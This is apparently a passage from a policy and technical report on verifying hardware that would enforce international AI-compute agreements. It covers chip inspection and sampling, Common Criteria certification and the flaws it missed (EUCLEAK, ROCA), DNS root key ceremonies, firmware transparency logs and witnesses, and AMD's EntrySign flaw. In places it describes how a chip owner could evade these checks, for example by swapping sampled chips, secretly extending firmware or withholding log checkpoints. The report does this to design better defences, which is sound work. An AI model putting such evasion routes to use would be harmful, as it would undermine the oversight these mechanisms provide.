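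The drawback of infrared imaging is its low resolution. Light with a wavelength of about one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) cannot show details much smaller than half a micrometre through an ordinary lens. The average cell on the 28-nanometre test chip was about 0.8 micrometres across, so it would appear as a blur, and the vias inside it would not show up at all. The average cell on the 90-nanometre chip was about 2.1 micrometres across, but its vias would still be too small to identify reliably. Infrared should therefore reveal a swapped die, a missing memory or a large added block, but it would not reveal that two cells had been exchanged.

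Researchers have used X-rays to produce detailed three-dimensional images of chips without destroying them, but Dorschel and colleagues note that this has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Ordinary X-ray machines are still useful for finding an extra die in a package.

Some protective measures may interfere with inspection. AMD's new tamper-resistant chips have a sensor layer over the whole back, the side inspectors would want to photograph in infrared, and a secure enclosure would hide the chip completely. Inspectors would need to photograph the chip before anyone adds these protections, then track it until it is sealed.

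Electrical tests also leave the chip intact, and open RTL makes them more powerful. Huang suggests feeding random inputs to both the chip and a simulation of its published design, since a mismatch in their outputs could point to hidden logic. Another test runs part of the chip faster and faster until it fails, because extra circuitry slows the signals it connects to. Huang acknowledges that such tests cannot rule out a backdoor, but they limit what an attacker can add unnoticed. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes using power measurements to check more chips, since laboratories usually image only small samples or parts they already suspect.

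### How many chips to open

If an attacker alters the masks, every chip made with them carries the change, so opening one is enough if the inspection method can detect the change. Sampling matters when only some chips are different, for example because a state has made a separate batch for its own data centres.

The formula for flexHEG's random inspections works here too, but *p* now stands for the fraction of altered chips and *k* for the number that inspectors open. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is:

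1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1% of chips are altered, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, because the chance of including none is 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%. If 10% are altered, 29 samples are enough, but if only 0.1% are, inspectors need 2,995. Dividing three by the altered fraction gives roughly the number of samples needed. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 299 samples work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. At 36 hours each, photographing 299 small chips would take ten microscopes about 45 days, not counting preparation.

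These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip in the sample. If they independently recognise each one only half the time, 299 samples give a 78% chance of detection. They can fairly easily compensate by doubling the sample to 598, which brings the chance back to 95%.

Opening more chips does not help if every altered chip contains the same change and the inspection method cannot detect it, for example because it cannot distinguish two cells. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that their method can detect the attacker's change, and the sample has a 95% chance of including an altered chip. The overall chance of detection is then 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%, and opening more chips can never raise it above 50%. It would be better to spend the money on a second kind of test.

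The owner could also defeat sampling by learning which chips the inspectors have chosen and replacing the altered ones with clean ones before they reach the laboratory. If the owner replaces all of them, the chance of detection is zero. If the owner replaces only nine in ten, the effective fraction of altered chips falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 299 samples give only a 26% chance of detection.

Inspectors should choose which chips to open at random, as late as possible, and keep them in sight afterwards. They could also ask each chip to sign a fresh challenge just before they open it, to show that it is the device they selected. This fails if someone has copied an altered chip's key into a clean one. One participant in the forum thread *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* thought destructive methods were the most potent but also the hardest to build a protocol around.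 Two rival states could at least each take their own sample to their own laboratory, so neither would have to trust the other's results.

### Watching the factory

Inspectors could also watch production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests on-site inspections to confirm that foundries make only authorised designs. Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues patented a more detailed check in *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (2021). It builds a three-dimensional image of the chip from measurements taken during production and compares it with one built from the layout, to catch swapped or additional masks. This could cover far more chips than delayering, but the measurements come from the factory's own equipment, so a government that distrusts the factory would want to control the instruments or bring its own.

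Record-keeping is easier to introduce. *Silicon Provenance*, from the semiconductor trade association SEMI, describes digital signatures and hashes that link the design files, the manufacturing records and the finished chip. If both governments sign the hash of an approved layout, nobody can substitute a different file unnoticed on the way to the foundry. But the hash covers only the file, and an engineer can change the dopants in the chip without changing the file.

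Split manufacturing divides production between two foundries. The first makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and the second adds the upper layers of wiring. The first foundry then has trouble working out which cells check a signature and which do something harmless, so it doesn't know what to attack. Two rival blocs could each make one half. However, this protection requires keeping the full design from the first foundry, which conflicts with the rest of the verification scheme because that depends on publishing the design. The first foundry could probably reconstruct much of the missing wiring from the published RTL.

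CPS-VO's *Verifiable Hardware* describes a research project that tries to remove the need to trust the factory by having chips prove that each of their results is correct. Such a proof would expose a wrong result, but it would not show whether the chip also leaks its keys.

Ilhan and colleagues would match the level of assurance to the chip's importance. In flexHEG, the guarantee processor would presumably need the highest level. It could use an older process and a library without lookalike cells, and inspectors could delayer a random sample and examine the dopants in its random number generator. The accelerator beside it might get only signed records, electrical tests and a check for swapped dies. Those checks could miss a Trojan that falsifies the accelerator's operation counts, so the guarantee processor would have to recalculate some of the accelerator's work, as Petrie and Aarne propose.

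Ilhan and colleagues favour having neutral third-party authorities do the checking, and sharing data in ways that protect confidential information. An authority could hold the layout, compare it with pictures of the sampled chips, and report only the mismatches. This seems most useful for accelerators, whose makers will not show their layouts to a rival government. Both governments would already have the layout of a jointly designed guarantee processor, so they could do the comparison themselves.

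## Common Criteria: how states already certify each other's security hardware

Governments already accept some of each other's security evaluations under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products, from network routers to the chips in bank cards. Patel, who used to evaluate products at an American laboratory, reports in *SoK* (2026) that more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. An evaluation usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Common Criteria is the closest existing system to the neutral checking authorities that Ilhan and colleagues want, so its record gives some idea of what an international certifier of enforcement hardware could achieve.

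### From a security target to a certificate

In July 2025, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, certified a family of security chips from the German company Infineon (BSI, 2025). The process began with a security target, a document in which Infineon defined the product and listed its security claims. A laboratory tests a product only against the claims in its security target.

A security target usually follows a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, so that similar products can be compared. The current profile for security chips comes from an industry association and was sponsored by Infineon and three other large companies, according to Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026). These companies therefore help write the requirements for their own products.

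The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory. Infineon used TÜV Informationstechnik, a German company that BSI has licensed for this work. The laboratory studied the design documents, repeated some of Infineon's own tests and tried to break the chips' security. The assurance level, which runs from EAL 1 to EAL 7, determines how deeply the laboratory has to look. It evaluated Infineon's chips at EAL 6. The laboratory finished on 1 July. BSI reviewed its work and issued the certificate nine days later.

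The certificate means that the laboratory's most capable simulated attackers failed to break the product when it was used according to all of Infineon's instructions. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the laboratory's report and the full security target are confidential. BSI publishes a summary and a shortened version of the target.

Patel warns that a manufacturer can also leave important functions out of the evaluation by assigning them to the product's surroundings. A security target might assume, for example, that some other system checks users' passwords. The security target for a guarantee processor could similarly assume that the AI chip counts its own operations accurately. A laboratory could then correctly certify a processor that signs false reports. Rival governments would need to write the security target together, because whoever writes it decides what the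 evaluation leaves out.

### Where recognition stops

The worldwide agreement is called the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some members, including the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India, issue certificates, while others, such as the United Kingdom, only accept them.

Members of this arrangement generally have to recognize each other's certificates only up to EAL 2, the second-lowest level, so other members only have to treat Infineon's EAL 6 certificate as EAL 2. A smaller European agreement, SOGIS, covers certificates up to EAL 4 for most products and higher levels for smartcards and some other security hardware. The United States has stopped using assurance levels and tests every product in a category against the same protection profile. So even close allies do not automatically accept each other's most demanding evaluations, the kind that enforcement hardware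 would need.

China and Russia do not belong to the arrangement. China has adopted the text of Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, and a state centre called CNITSEC evaluates products against it. China also has separate standards and certificates for cryptographic products. A Chinese and an American laboratory could therefore test the same chip in much the same way, but neither government would have to accept the other's result. Both would also have reason to refuse, because the National Security Agency runs the American scheme and analysts generally regard CNITSEC as part of China's Ministry of State Security.

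Two other schemes also certify security hardware. The United States and Canada jointly validate cryptographic modules against FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US standard. It has four levels and is narrower than Common Criteria, covering only the part of a product that handles keys and encryption. The European Union's newer scheme, EUCC, keeps the Common Criteria tests but places certificates under EU law. BSI notes that normally only national authorities can issue certificates at EUCC's "high" level. An Infineon chip received one in April 2026, valid for five years, but under BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), worldwide recognition is still limited to EAL 2.

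### EUCLEAK: a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

On 3 September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described a flaw in Infineon's security chips. Thomas Roche, who works at NinjaLab, a small French company that tests such chips, found that the time taken by one step in making a digital signature varied slightly with a secret number. Infineon's protection against this was too weak. An attacker who opened the device and held a probe near the chip for a few minutes could record the timing differences and later calculate the private key. The basic equipment cost about €10,000, and the calculation took about a day.

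Roche carried out the full attack on a smartcard and on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. He also found strong evidence of the flaw in Infineon's TPMs, chips that help a computer check its start-up software and prove to others what that software is. An AI chip's root of trust does a similar job, and the chip's owner has unsupervised access to the hardware for far more than a few minutes.

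The flaw had existed for at least 14 years and, by Roche's count, went unnoticed in "about 80" evaluations. His chart lists 77 certification reports between 2010 and 2024, plus 27 reports on smaller changes to certified products. All were at the highest or second-highest of the five levels for resistance to attack. There were fewer than 77 fresh examinations, however, because many reports were repeat certifications of the same chip, and laboratories can reuse earlier results, as happened with the certificate of July 2025.

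Roche hints at why the laboratories missed the flaw but does not fully explain it. The laboratories could read the source code, so secrecy was not the reason. But nobody had published an attack of this kind on the algorithm Infineon used, and a 2020 academic paper had described the algorithm as "considered safe", while noting that its steps depended on its input. Evaluators who concentrated on known attacks would have had little reason to suspect the algorithm.

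Money and time probably mattered too. Roche noticed the uneven timing early on, but his first attack failed and he gave up in 2023. He returned to the project and succeeded in March 2024, about two years after he began. A laboratory that a manufacturer has hired to finish an evaluation is unlikely to spend that long on an uncertain lead, but a rival state's intelligence agency might.

### ROCA: a flaw that needed no access to the chip

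Certification had already missed a serious flaw in Infineon's chips. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found that an Infineon software library generated keys with a hidden pattern. Anyone with a device's public key could use the pattern to calculate its private key, which would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing for a common key length. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be hundreds of times higher.

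| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Infineon | 1 February 2017 | 19 April 2024 |
| Made public | 16 October 2017 | 3 September 2024 |
| In certified products since | 2012 or earlier | 2010 |
| What an attacker needs | The public key | A few minutes with the opened device |
| How researchers found it | Statistics on many generated keys | Measurements of a running chip |

ROCA is the more embarrassing failure for the certifiers. The affected devices had certificates under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw by collecting a large number of keys from smartcards and looking for patterns, without source code or reverse engineering. A laboratory could have done the same.

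A similar flaw would be especially damaging to flexHEG, because the published tables of device keys would give everyone the information needed to work out the private keys. A secure enclosure would not protect against this, though it would make an attack like EUCLEAK harder.

One flaw can also affect many products. *Chain of trust* (2024) found that over 10% of all products with Common Criteria certificates rely on just a dozen chips. *sec-certs* (2023) reports that disorganised paperwork makes it difficult to work out which products are affected. A product may also contain an affected chip without being vulnerable. Some German identity cards contain Infineon chips of the affected type, but heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that the cards are not vulnerable. Under a treaty, a register of devices would make the affected ones easier to find.

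Evaluation may still be useful despite these two cases. Laboratories' reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot count the flaws that evaluators caught before a product went on sale. *sec-certs* also found that certain security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. But a state should not treat a certificate as proof that a chip has no serious flaws.

### When a patch outruns its certificate

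A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. If the manufacturer fixes a flaw, the fixed version counts as a different product, and customers have to choose between the certified version with the known flaw and the uncertified fixed one. Patel describes a similar problem in American evaluations, where a cryptographic algorithm's certificate may be older than the patch in the product. The laboratory cannot continue until somebody resolves the mismatch.

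For a small change to a certified product, the manufacturer can apply for maintenance, which extends the existing certificate to the new version after a fairly light check. A larger change requires recertification, in which a laboratory evaluates the new version but can reuse earlier results for unchanged parts. BSI also recommends regularly reassessing unchanged products, perhaps once a year, because attackers keep learning new methods. Its certificates expire after five years at most.

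EUCLEAK shows how long a certified repair can take. Infineon learned of the flaw on 19 April 2024 and told Roche on 26 July that it had a working patch. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI then issued three new certificates for TPMs with corrected software. BSI's *Zertifizierte Produkte* dates two of them to 9 and 14 October, 11 weeks after the patch was ready and almost six months after the first report. By then the attack had been public for five weeks. In the flexHEG example, firmware expires after three months, so the approvers would have had to extend the flawed version at least once while they waited for the certified repair.

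Other products took longer, and some will never get a patch. In most cases, nobody can update the affected library on a chip already in use. A BSI spokesperson told heise online that some products could receive updates, while owners of others might have to manage the risk. In the conference talk *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) listed 12 certificates issued since the disclosure and marked nine as covering products with the vulnerable library.

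The July 2025 certificate covers three library versions that Roche lists as affected and one that he lists as fixed. The affected versions may have been certified because their manuals now tell customers how to work around the flaw. Infineon reissued those manuals in August 2024, after Roche's private report, and the certificate holds only for customers who follow them. That condition may be acceptable for a bank that wants its cards to be secure, but the owner of an AI chip might want the flaw to remain.

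The EU scheme has a faster procedure for critical vulnerabilities. A manufacturer whose patching process was certified in advance can distribute a patch while the laboratory is still evaluating it. This is sensible when the manufacturer and its customers both want a secure product. Under a treaty, however, a manufacturer could call a change urgent and install code that the other side had not examined.

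### What an international certifier would need

An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on mutual recognition, since even allies limit it to the lower assurance levels. Each government would probably insist on its own evaluation and approve only chips that passed it. An international body could organise the shared work, such as writing the security target, supplying sample chips to both sides and keeping a record of results.

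The certifier would need published source code, as EUCLEAK shows. Roche spent much of his two years reconstructing an algorithm that the evaluators could read. He also declined Infineon's offer of a patched chip to test, because confirming the repair without the code would have been hard. Published code would have made both tasks much easier, though publishing Caliptra's code did not prevent its August flaw.

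The certifier would also need *laboratories chosen by rivals*. Common Criteria lets the manufacturer choose and pay its evaluator, and an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The SAFE audits of Caliptra raise a similar concern. A laboratory working for a rival government would have a reason to look much harder for flaws, but it might also fail a good chip for political reasons. The certifier could require any laboratory that rejects a chip to demonstrate the flaw to the other side's laboratory, which would make a false rejection difficult to sustain. A laboratory could still find a real flaw, approve the chip anyway and tell its own government's hackers about the flaw. Neither side can rule this out, so each has to rely on its own laboratory to find the same flaw.

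*Re-evaluation of each update* fits well with flexHEG's voting scheme. Each approver would sign new firmware only after its own laboratory had checked the code, so the signature could also serve as the firmware's certificate. But re-evaluation could be too slow. Flaws in early versions might require new firmware every month, whereas BSI's last two certificates for one Infineon chip family are 18 months apart. A small guarantee processor with public code would be faster to check than a commercial product, particularly if laboratories reran automated tests and examined only what had changed. Even so, a slow laboratory could delay a repair for everyone.

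Finally, the body would need *power to withdraw approval*. BSI can revoke a certificate if somebody finds an exploitable flaw, and it requires Infineon to report any vulnerability immediately. Customers can keep using the chips after a revocation. Withdrawal by a treaty body would have more effect, because verifiers could refuse attestation reports from any chip running the rejected firmware. But if the flaw were in read-only code, withdrawal would discredit every chip of that design at once, possibly millions. The body would then need a temporary measure, such as accepting the chips for a few months while inspectors watched the data centres.

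Existing proposals leave most of this open. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that rivals would need multilateral audits of hardware and software to be confident that there were no secret backdoors, but it does not propose a body to carry them out. The board finds verification hardware attractive partly because rivals may not be able to agree on a trusted third party to do the auditing. But they would still need a trusted auditor to check the hardware before they could rely on it. Experts' estimates of feasibility in the brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

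*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific proposal. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Their draft treaty would set up a Coalition Technical Body with separate divisions for tracking chips and for verifying their use. The body could also propose changes to the technical safeguards. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while the members developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that might later reduce the need for inspections. A certifier would fit naturally within the technical body.

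The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council above the technical body, and each could veto the body's decisions. The body's director could make some urgent changes alone for 30 days, but only to the limits on training, cluster size and research. The vetoes would create the same dilemma for certification as for flexHEG's firmware extensions. If a chip's approval lasted until the body withdrew it, either state could veto the withdrawal and keep using its own flawed chips. If approval expired unless both states renewed it, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to renew.

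## Signing keys held by many people, and public logs of firmware

Somebody has to hold the keys that sign enforcement hardware's firmware, no matter who certifies the hardware, and the other parties need a way to find out what those keys have signed. The internet's domain name system is a long-running example of shared control over a key. Public logs of firmware, which are newer, are meant to help other parties detect firmware signed in secret.

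### The key at the top of the domain name system

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. At the top is a small file, the root zone, which lists where to look up .org, .cn and every other ending. Digital signatures protect the answers from forgery, and each signature depends on one above it, up to the root. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for other computers, store the root's public key and accept signed answers that trace back to it.

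The root has two keys. Verisign, an American company, uses one to sign the root zone whenever its contents change. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, controls the other, the key-signing key, and uses it only to sign the root's set of keys. ICANN needs it about four times a year, so an elaborate procedure is practical.

The private key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that hold keys and sign with them. ICANN keeps modules at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, and each site has seven "crypto officers". IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, requires three of the seven to take part before a module will sign, and bars anyone affiliated with ICANN or Verisign from serving as an officer (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025).

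The credentials that activate the module, traditionally smartcards, stay at the site in safe deposit boxes, and each officer takes home the key to one box. Opening a box also requires a guard key, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* assigns to the staff member running the ceremony. The smartcards' PIN adds no security, because the published policy sets it to 11223344 for every card.

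Another seven outsiders hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir invented the classic way to split such a secret, which represents it as the height at which a random curve crosses the vertical axis. For a threshold of five, the curve is a polynomial of degree four, and each person gets one other point on it. Any five of these points determine the curve and therefore the secret, but four are compatible with every possible secret.

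In flexHEG's *k*-of-*n* signing, each approver has its own private key and the chip counts signatures. The DNS root instead has a single private key and produces a single signature, so a resolver cannot check who attended. Only the security module enforces the three-of-seven rule.

### What happens at a ceremony

CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the procedure:

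1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends ICANN a file of the public keys for the next quarter, divided into nine periods of about ten days.
2. At the site, staff take the module and a laptop out of the safes, and the officers collect their credentials from the boxes.
3. Staff start the laptop from a DVD, which nobody can overwrite, and connect the module. The officers then activate it.
4. The laptop reads Verisign's file and shows its hash as 32 words, one for each byte. In one ceremony they began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".
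5. A Verisign employee, whose identity staff have checked, reads out the words for Verisign's own copy. Everyone compares them with the screen, which would expose a file that someone had swapped on the way.
6. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign. Staff save the signatures on a USB drive, and ICANN usually sends them to Verisign the next day.

Anyone can watch the broadcast, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites a few observers to attend in person. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lets the public check the 12 August ceremony afterwards by providing the script with the participants' annotations, footage from three audit cameras, the laptop's operating system and its hash, and logs from the laptop and the module.

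The August logs list four alternative signing runs. ICANN was about to replace the key and wanted signatures ready whether it went ahead, waited or backed out. So there were several valid but conflicting files for the same period, as in the secret-extension problem that worried C in the flexHEG example. But ICANN published the logs, so anyone could find out about the alternatives.

Officers could not travel during the pandemic, so two ceremonies, in April 2020 and February 2021, each produced signatures for three quarters, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. Normally no signature may expire more than 180 days ahead. Sixteen days before the April ceremony, ICANN changed its policy to allow later expiry dates in an emergency, provided it kept those signatures locked away until shortly before they were needed. The approvers of AI chip firmware could store extensions in the same way, so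 that a crisis did not shut down every data centre. But whoever held the stored files could then prolong the old rules without asking anyone.

### Changing the key in 2018 and 2026

Replacing the key is harder than using it, because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new one. ICANN publishes the new key in the root zone, signed with the old key. A resolver that sees it there for 30 days can add it to the keys it trusts.

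ICANN planned the first change of the root key for 11 October 2017. Some resolvers report which root keys they trust, and in the months before that date these reports were confusing. Some resolvers seemed to switch between trusting the new key and trusting only the old one, while others listed keys that had never belonged to the root. ICANN postponed the change and used the extra time to contact software developers and operators. It changed the key on 11 October 2018, and four days later ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption.

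*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that the next change was planned for three years later, but the pandemic delayed it. ICANN generated a new key in April 2023 and learned the same month that the manufacturer of its security modules was ending production without a successor. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the modules could not export a private key to another company's device. ICANN therefore abandoned the new key before using it, chose a module from the French company Thales, and generated another key in April 2024.

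This key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the reporting resolvers trusted it. ICANN switched to it on schedule on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change was complete and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and begin deleting it that April.

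Such a change would be harder with AI chips. A chip that sat in a warehouse for the 21 months between the new key's publication and the switch would have only the old key when turned on, and would reject everything signed with the new one. Some devices also keep trusting old keys for too long. About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still store the root key that ICANN revoked in 2019. If AI chips kept trusting a retired key, a thief who had it could still sign firmware that they would accept.

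### What the ceremony leaves to trust

The ceremony protects well against a dishonest employee, a stolen credential or a swapped file. It protects less well against the company that made the security module, because outsiders cannot inspect its internals. A flaw like ROCA, which let attackers calculate private keys from public ones, would defeat the procedure without anyone entering the building. Verisign has also moved its own root key from the discontinued module to a Thales one (Wessels, 2025, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*), so both root keys now depend on the same vendor.

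ICANN accepted level 3 certification for the new modules instead of the higher level 4. It considers the main difference to be level 4's active tamper monitoring, which erases the keys during a break-in even when the module is switched off. This monitoring needs constant power from a long-life battery, which can fail. ICANN decided it would respond to a break-in the same way with or without the feature. That is reasonable if it expects to notice a theft and replace the key, but much less so if the most likely intruder is the government of the country where the module is kept.

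Everyone also has to trust the host organisation. ICANN's staff run the ceremony, maintain the list of officers, hold the guard key and keep the modules between ceremonies. Staff cannot enter the ceremony room alone, and they store equipment in sealed, numbered bags, but ICANN sets these rules itself.

The host state is a bigger problem for rivals. ICANN and Verisign are American, both sites are in the United States, and the US Department of Commerce helped set up the system. The officers could refuse to travel, but a government that seized a site would find the modules and credentials inside and could drill open the boxes. The arrangement does not stop the host state from taking the key openly, but it makes secret misuse hard because the officers would probably notice the damage at the next ceremony.

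Copying the three-of-seven rule would not work for a treaty. Suppose the United States and China each named three officers and a neutral country named one. Either rival's three officers could then sign without anyone else. Raising the threshold to five would require at least one officer from each rival, because one side's three officers and the neutral one make only four. It would also give each rival a veto, since only four officers remain without its three.

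FlexHEG's separate keys suit rivals better, because each approver can keep its key on its own territory, in a module it chose, so no single vendor, host or government controls the result. Ceremonies would still be useful for jointly setting up what all chips share, such as the first table of approvers' public keys.

### What a hash tree proves

Recordings of a ceremony show only what happened in the room, so they cannot rule out that someone copied the key years ago and now signs files elsewhere. A transparency log is a public record to which entries can only be added. If devices refuse any firmware that is missing from the log, a thief with a copied key would have to publish the malicious file there before devices would accept it.

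Such a log usually stores its entries in a hash tree. For a log of eight firmware files, the operator hashes each file, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this gives two hashes and finally one, the root hash. Changing any file would change the root hash. The operator signs the root hash together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint.

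A device can confirm that file 3 is in the log without having the other seven files. It needs only three hashes: the hash of file 4, the combined hash of files 1 and 2, and the combined hash of files 5 to 8. The device hashes file 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If it arrives at the root hash in the checkpoint, file 3 is in the log. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. For a log with a million entries, the proof contains only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, so it is easy to send with the firmware.

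A similar proof shows that a newer checkpoint includes everything in an older one, in the same order. Neither proof shows whether the firmware is safe, so somebody still has to read the log and investigate entries that look wrong.

### Why a log needs witnesses

A dishonest operator can keep two logs, showing one with the malicious firmware only to the target device and a clean one to everyone else. Both have valid signatures and proofs, so neither the device nor the public notices. Readers of the logs could compare checkpoints, but according to slides published by IACR, an association of cryptographers, such gossip does not protect against a compromised system.

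The remedy in the slides is to have outside parties, called witnesses, sign the checkpoints as well. Each witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed, and signs a new one only if the operator proves that it extends the old one. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting histories. The device accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

How many signatures are enough follows from simple counting. If a device requires *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, two conflicting histories need 2*k* signatures between them, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, the numbers are:

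| Signatures required | Witnesses who must cheat to create two histories | Witnesses who can halt the log by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If only two witnesses were required, the operator could show one history to two honest witnesses and a different one to two more. The required number therefore has to be more than half of the witnesses.

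### Firmware logs in practice

Google has published a log of system images for its Pixel phones since 2023. An owner can connect a phone to a computer, read the hash of the installed system and check it against the log. The phone does not check the log when it starts, so it would still run an image that was signed secretly and left out of the log, and somebody would have to examine that particular phone to find out. In a more general design by Google, the device itself checks a proof, stored with its firmware, that the firmware is in the log.

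The Armored Witness, an open-source device for people who volunteer as witnesses, uses a public log for its own firmware. According to ArmoredWitness' *Transparency*, part of the project's documentation, each update package contains the firmware, a description of how the developers built it, a checkpoint and an inclusion proof. Before installing the update, the device checks the checkpoint's signature, the inclusion proof and the firmware's hash. It repeats these checks every time it starts, with each layer of software checking the next. The device also has rollback protection, and someone must flip a physical switch to load the recovery firmware.

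These checks require the log operator's signature on the checkpoint but, as documented, no signatures from other witnesses, so a dishonest operator could prepare a private log for one device. The developers also admit that they could have secretly set up a device with firmware that skips the checks. They offer a tool that lets the device's keeper copy the firmware out and compare it with the public log, which should expose either trick. This relies on the keeper wanting the device to run the publicly logged firmware. An AI chip's owner may not want that, so an inspector from the other side would have to run the tool.

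### Rebuilding the file from its source

A log entry shows that a firmware file exists, but the file is machine code, which is very hard to review. Source code is easier to review, but reviewers then need to know that the file was compiled from it. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler may insert the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published source with the same tools and settings gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the one the developer signed.

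Each entry in the Armored Witness log lists the exact version of the source, the compiler version, the settings and the expected hash. A program follows the log, rebuilds the firmware for each new entry and reports any mismatch. Two rival governments could each run such a program without having to trust the other's computers. Both would still have to examine the compiler, because a compiler with a backdoor would insert the same malicious code into both builds and the hashes would match.

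Reproducible builds need published source code, so they suit an open guarantee processor. For closed firmware like Nvidia's, a log could record only the hash of each file. A foreign government would learn that an update existed and could check whether chips in Virginia and Shanghai ran the same one, but it would not learn what the update did.

### Logs for AI chips

In the flexHEG example, A and B secretly extend version 7 of the firmware to escape a new cap. Suppose every guarantee processor also requires proof that an extension is in a public log. A and B can still sign the extension, but their chips won't accept it until it is in the log, where C can read it. This works even for chips that attestation cannot check because they are in a secret data centre and never report to anyone.

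The witnesses now matter as much as the approvers. If A, B and C run one witness each and chips require two signatures, A and B can create a private log for their own chips. If chips require all three, C can block every update by refusing to sign checkpoints, whatever they contain. Adding independent witnesses reduces both risks. Suppose there are six, making nine witnesses in total, and chips require seven signatures. At least five witnesses would then have to sign both of two conflicting histories, so A and B would have to recruit three of the independents, and C could not halt the log alone. The difficult part would be finding six organisations that the US and Chinese governments both consider independent.

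A signing key could also be restricted to messages that are already in a log. Strömberg's *Transparent transparency hardware* describes an app that does this on open-source security devices from Tillitis, a Swedish company. This would help with older devices that can check a signature but not an inclusion proof. It could also prevent secret extensions, but someone may have a copy of the key, which is also a weakness of Aarne and Petrie's idea of locking each approver's key in a guarantee processor.

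When an update repairs a flaw, publishing it means an attacker can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw and use it on chips that have not yet been patched. The log could include only the update's hash at first and the file later, but outsiders would then be unable to review the firmware before chips installed it.

A chip in a data centre with no internet connection can still check an inclusion proof, because everything it needs comes with the firmware. But the proof for version 7 remains valid after version 8 appears, and the chip cannot detect that the log has grown. An owner who prefers the old rules can withhold the new checkpoint.

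The chip could refuse to run once its latest checkpoint was more than, say, 30 days old. The DNS root has a similar limit, with signatures by its key-signing key valid for at most 21 days. Staff could carry a new checkpoint into the data centre on a USB drive, as they would an offline licence. Besides a trustworthy clock, the chip might need a rule that it may run only the newest firmware in the log. Otherwise the owner could keep delivering fresh checkpoints while running version 7 until it expired. Firmware enforces all of these rules, so a flaw in the code that checks signatures could let in an update that appears in no log.

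## When signed firmware and attestation failed

Shared signing keys and public logs help only if each chip checks signatures correctly and protects its own secrets. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways around both the signature checks and the protection of secrets in server processors from AMD and Intel. These general-purpose processors sit beside the AI chips in a server, and attestation for Nvidia's accelerators partly depends on them.

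### EntrySign: patches that AMD never signed

Microcode is the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD fixes mistakes in it with patches, and the processor checks AMD's signature before loading one. The signature should guarantee that every patch comes from AMD, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. This matters most to cloud customers who use SEV-SNP, an AMD feature that encrypts a customer's part of a server and attests to its state, so the customer does not have to trust the server's operator.

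In February 2025, five Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw that let them load patches AMD had never signed, without needing AMD's private key. AMD signs a short hash of each patch. A proper hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same hash, but AMD instead used CMAC, a function that lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that a message is genuine. Anyone who knows the CMAC key can make a different file with the same CMAC value, so AMD's signature on the original file is also valid for the new one.

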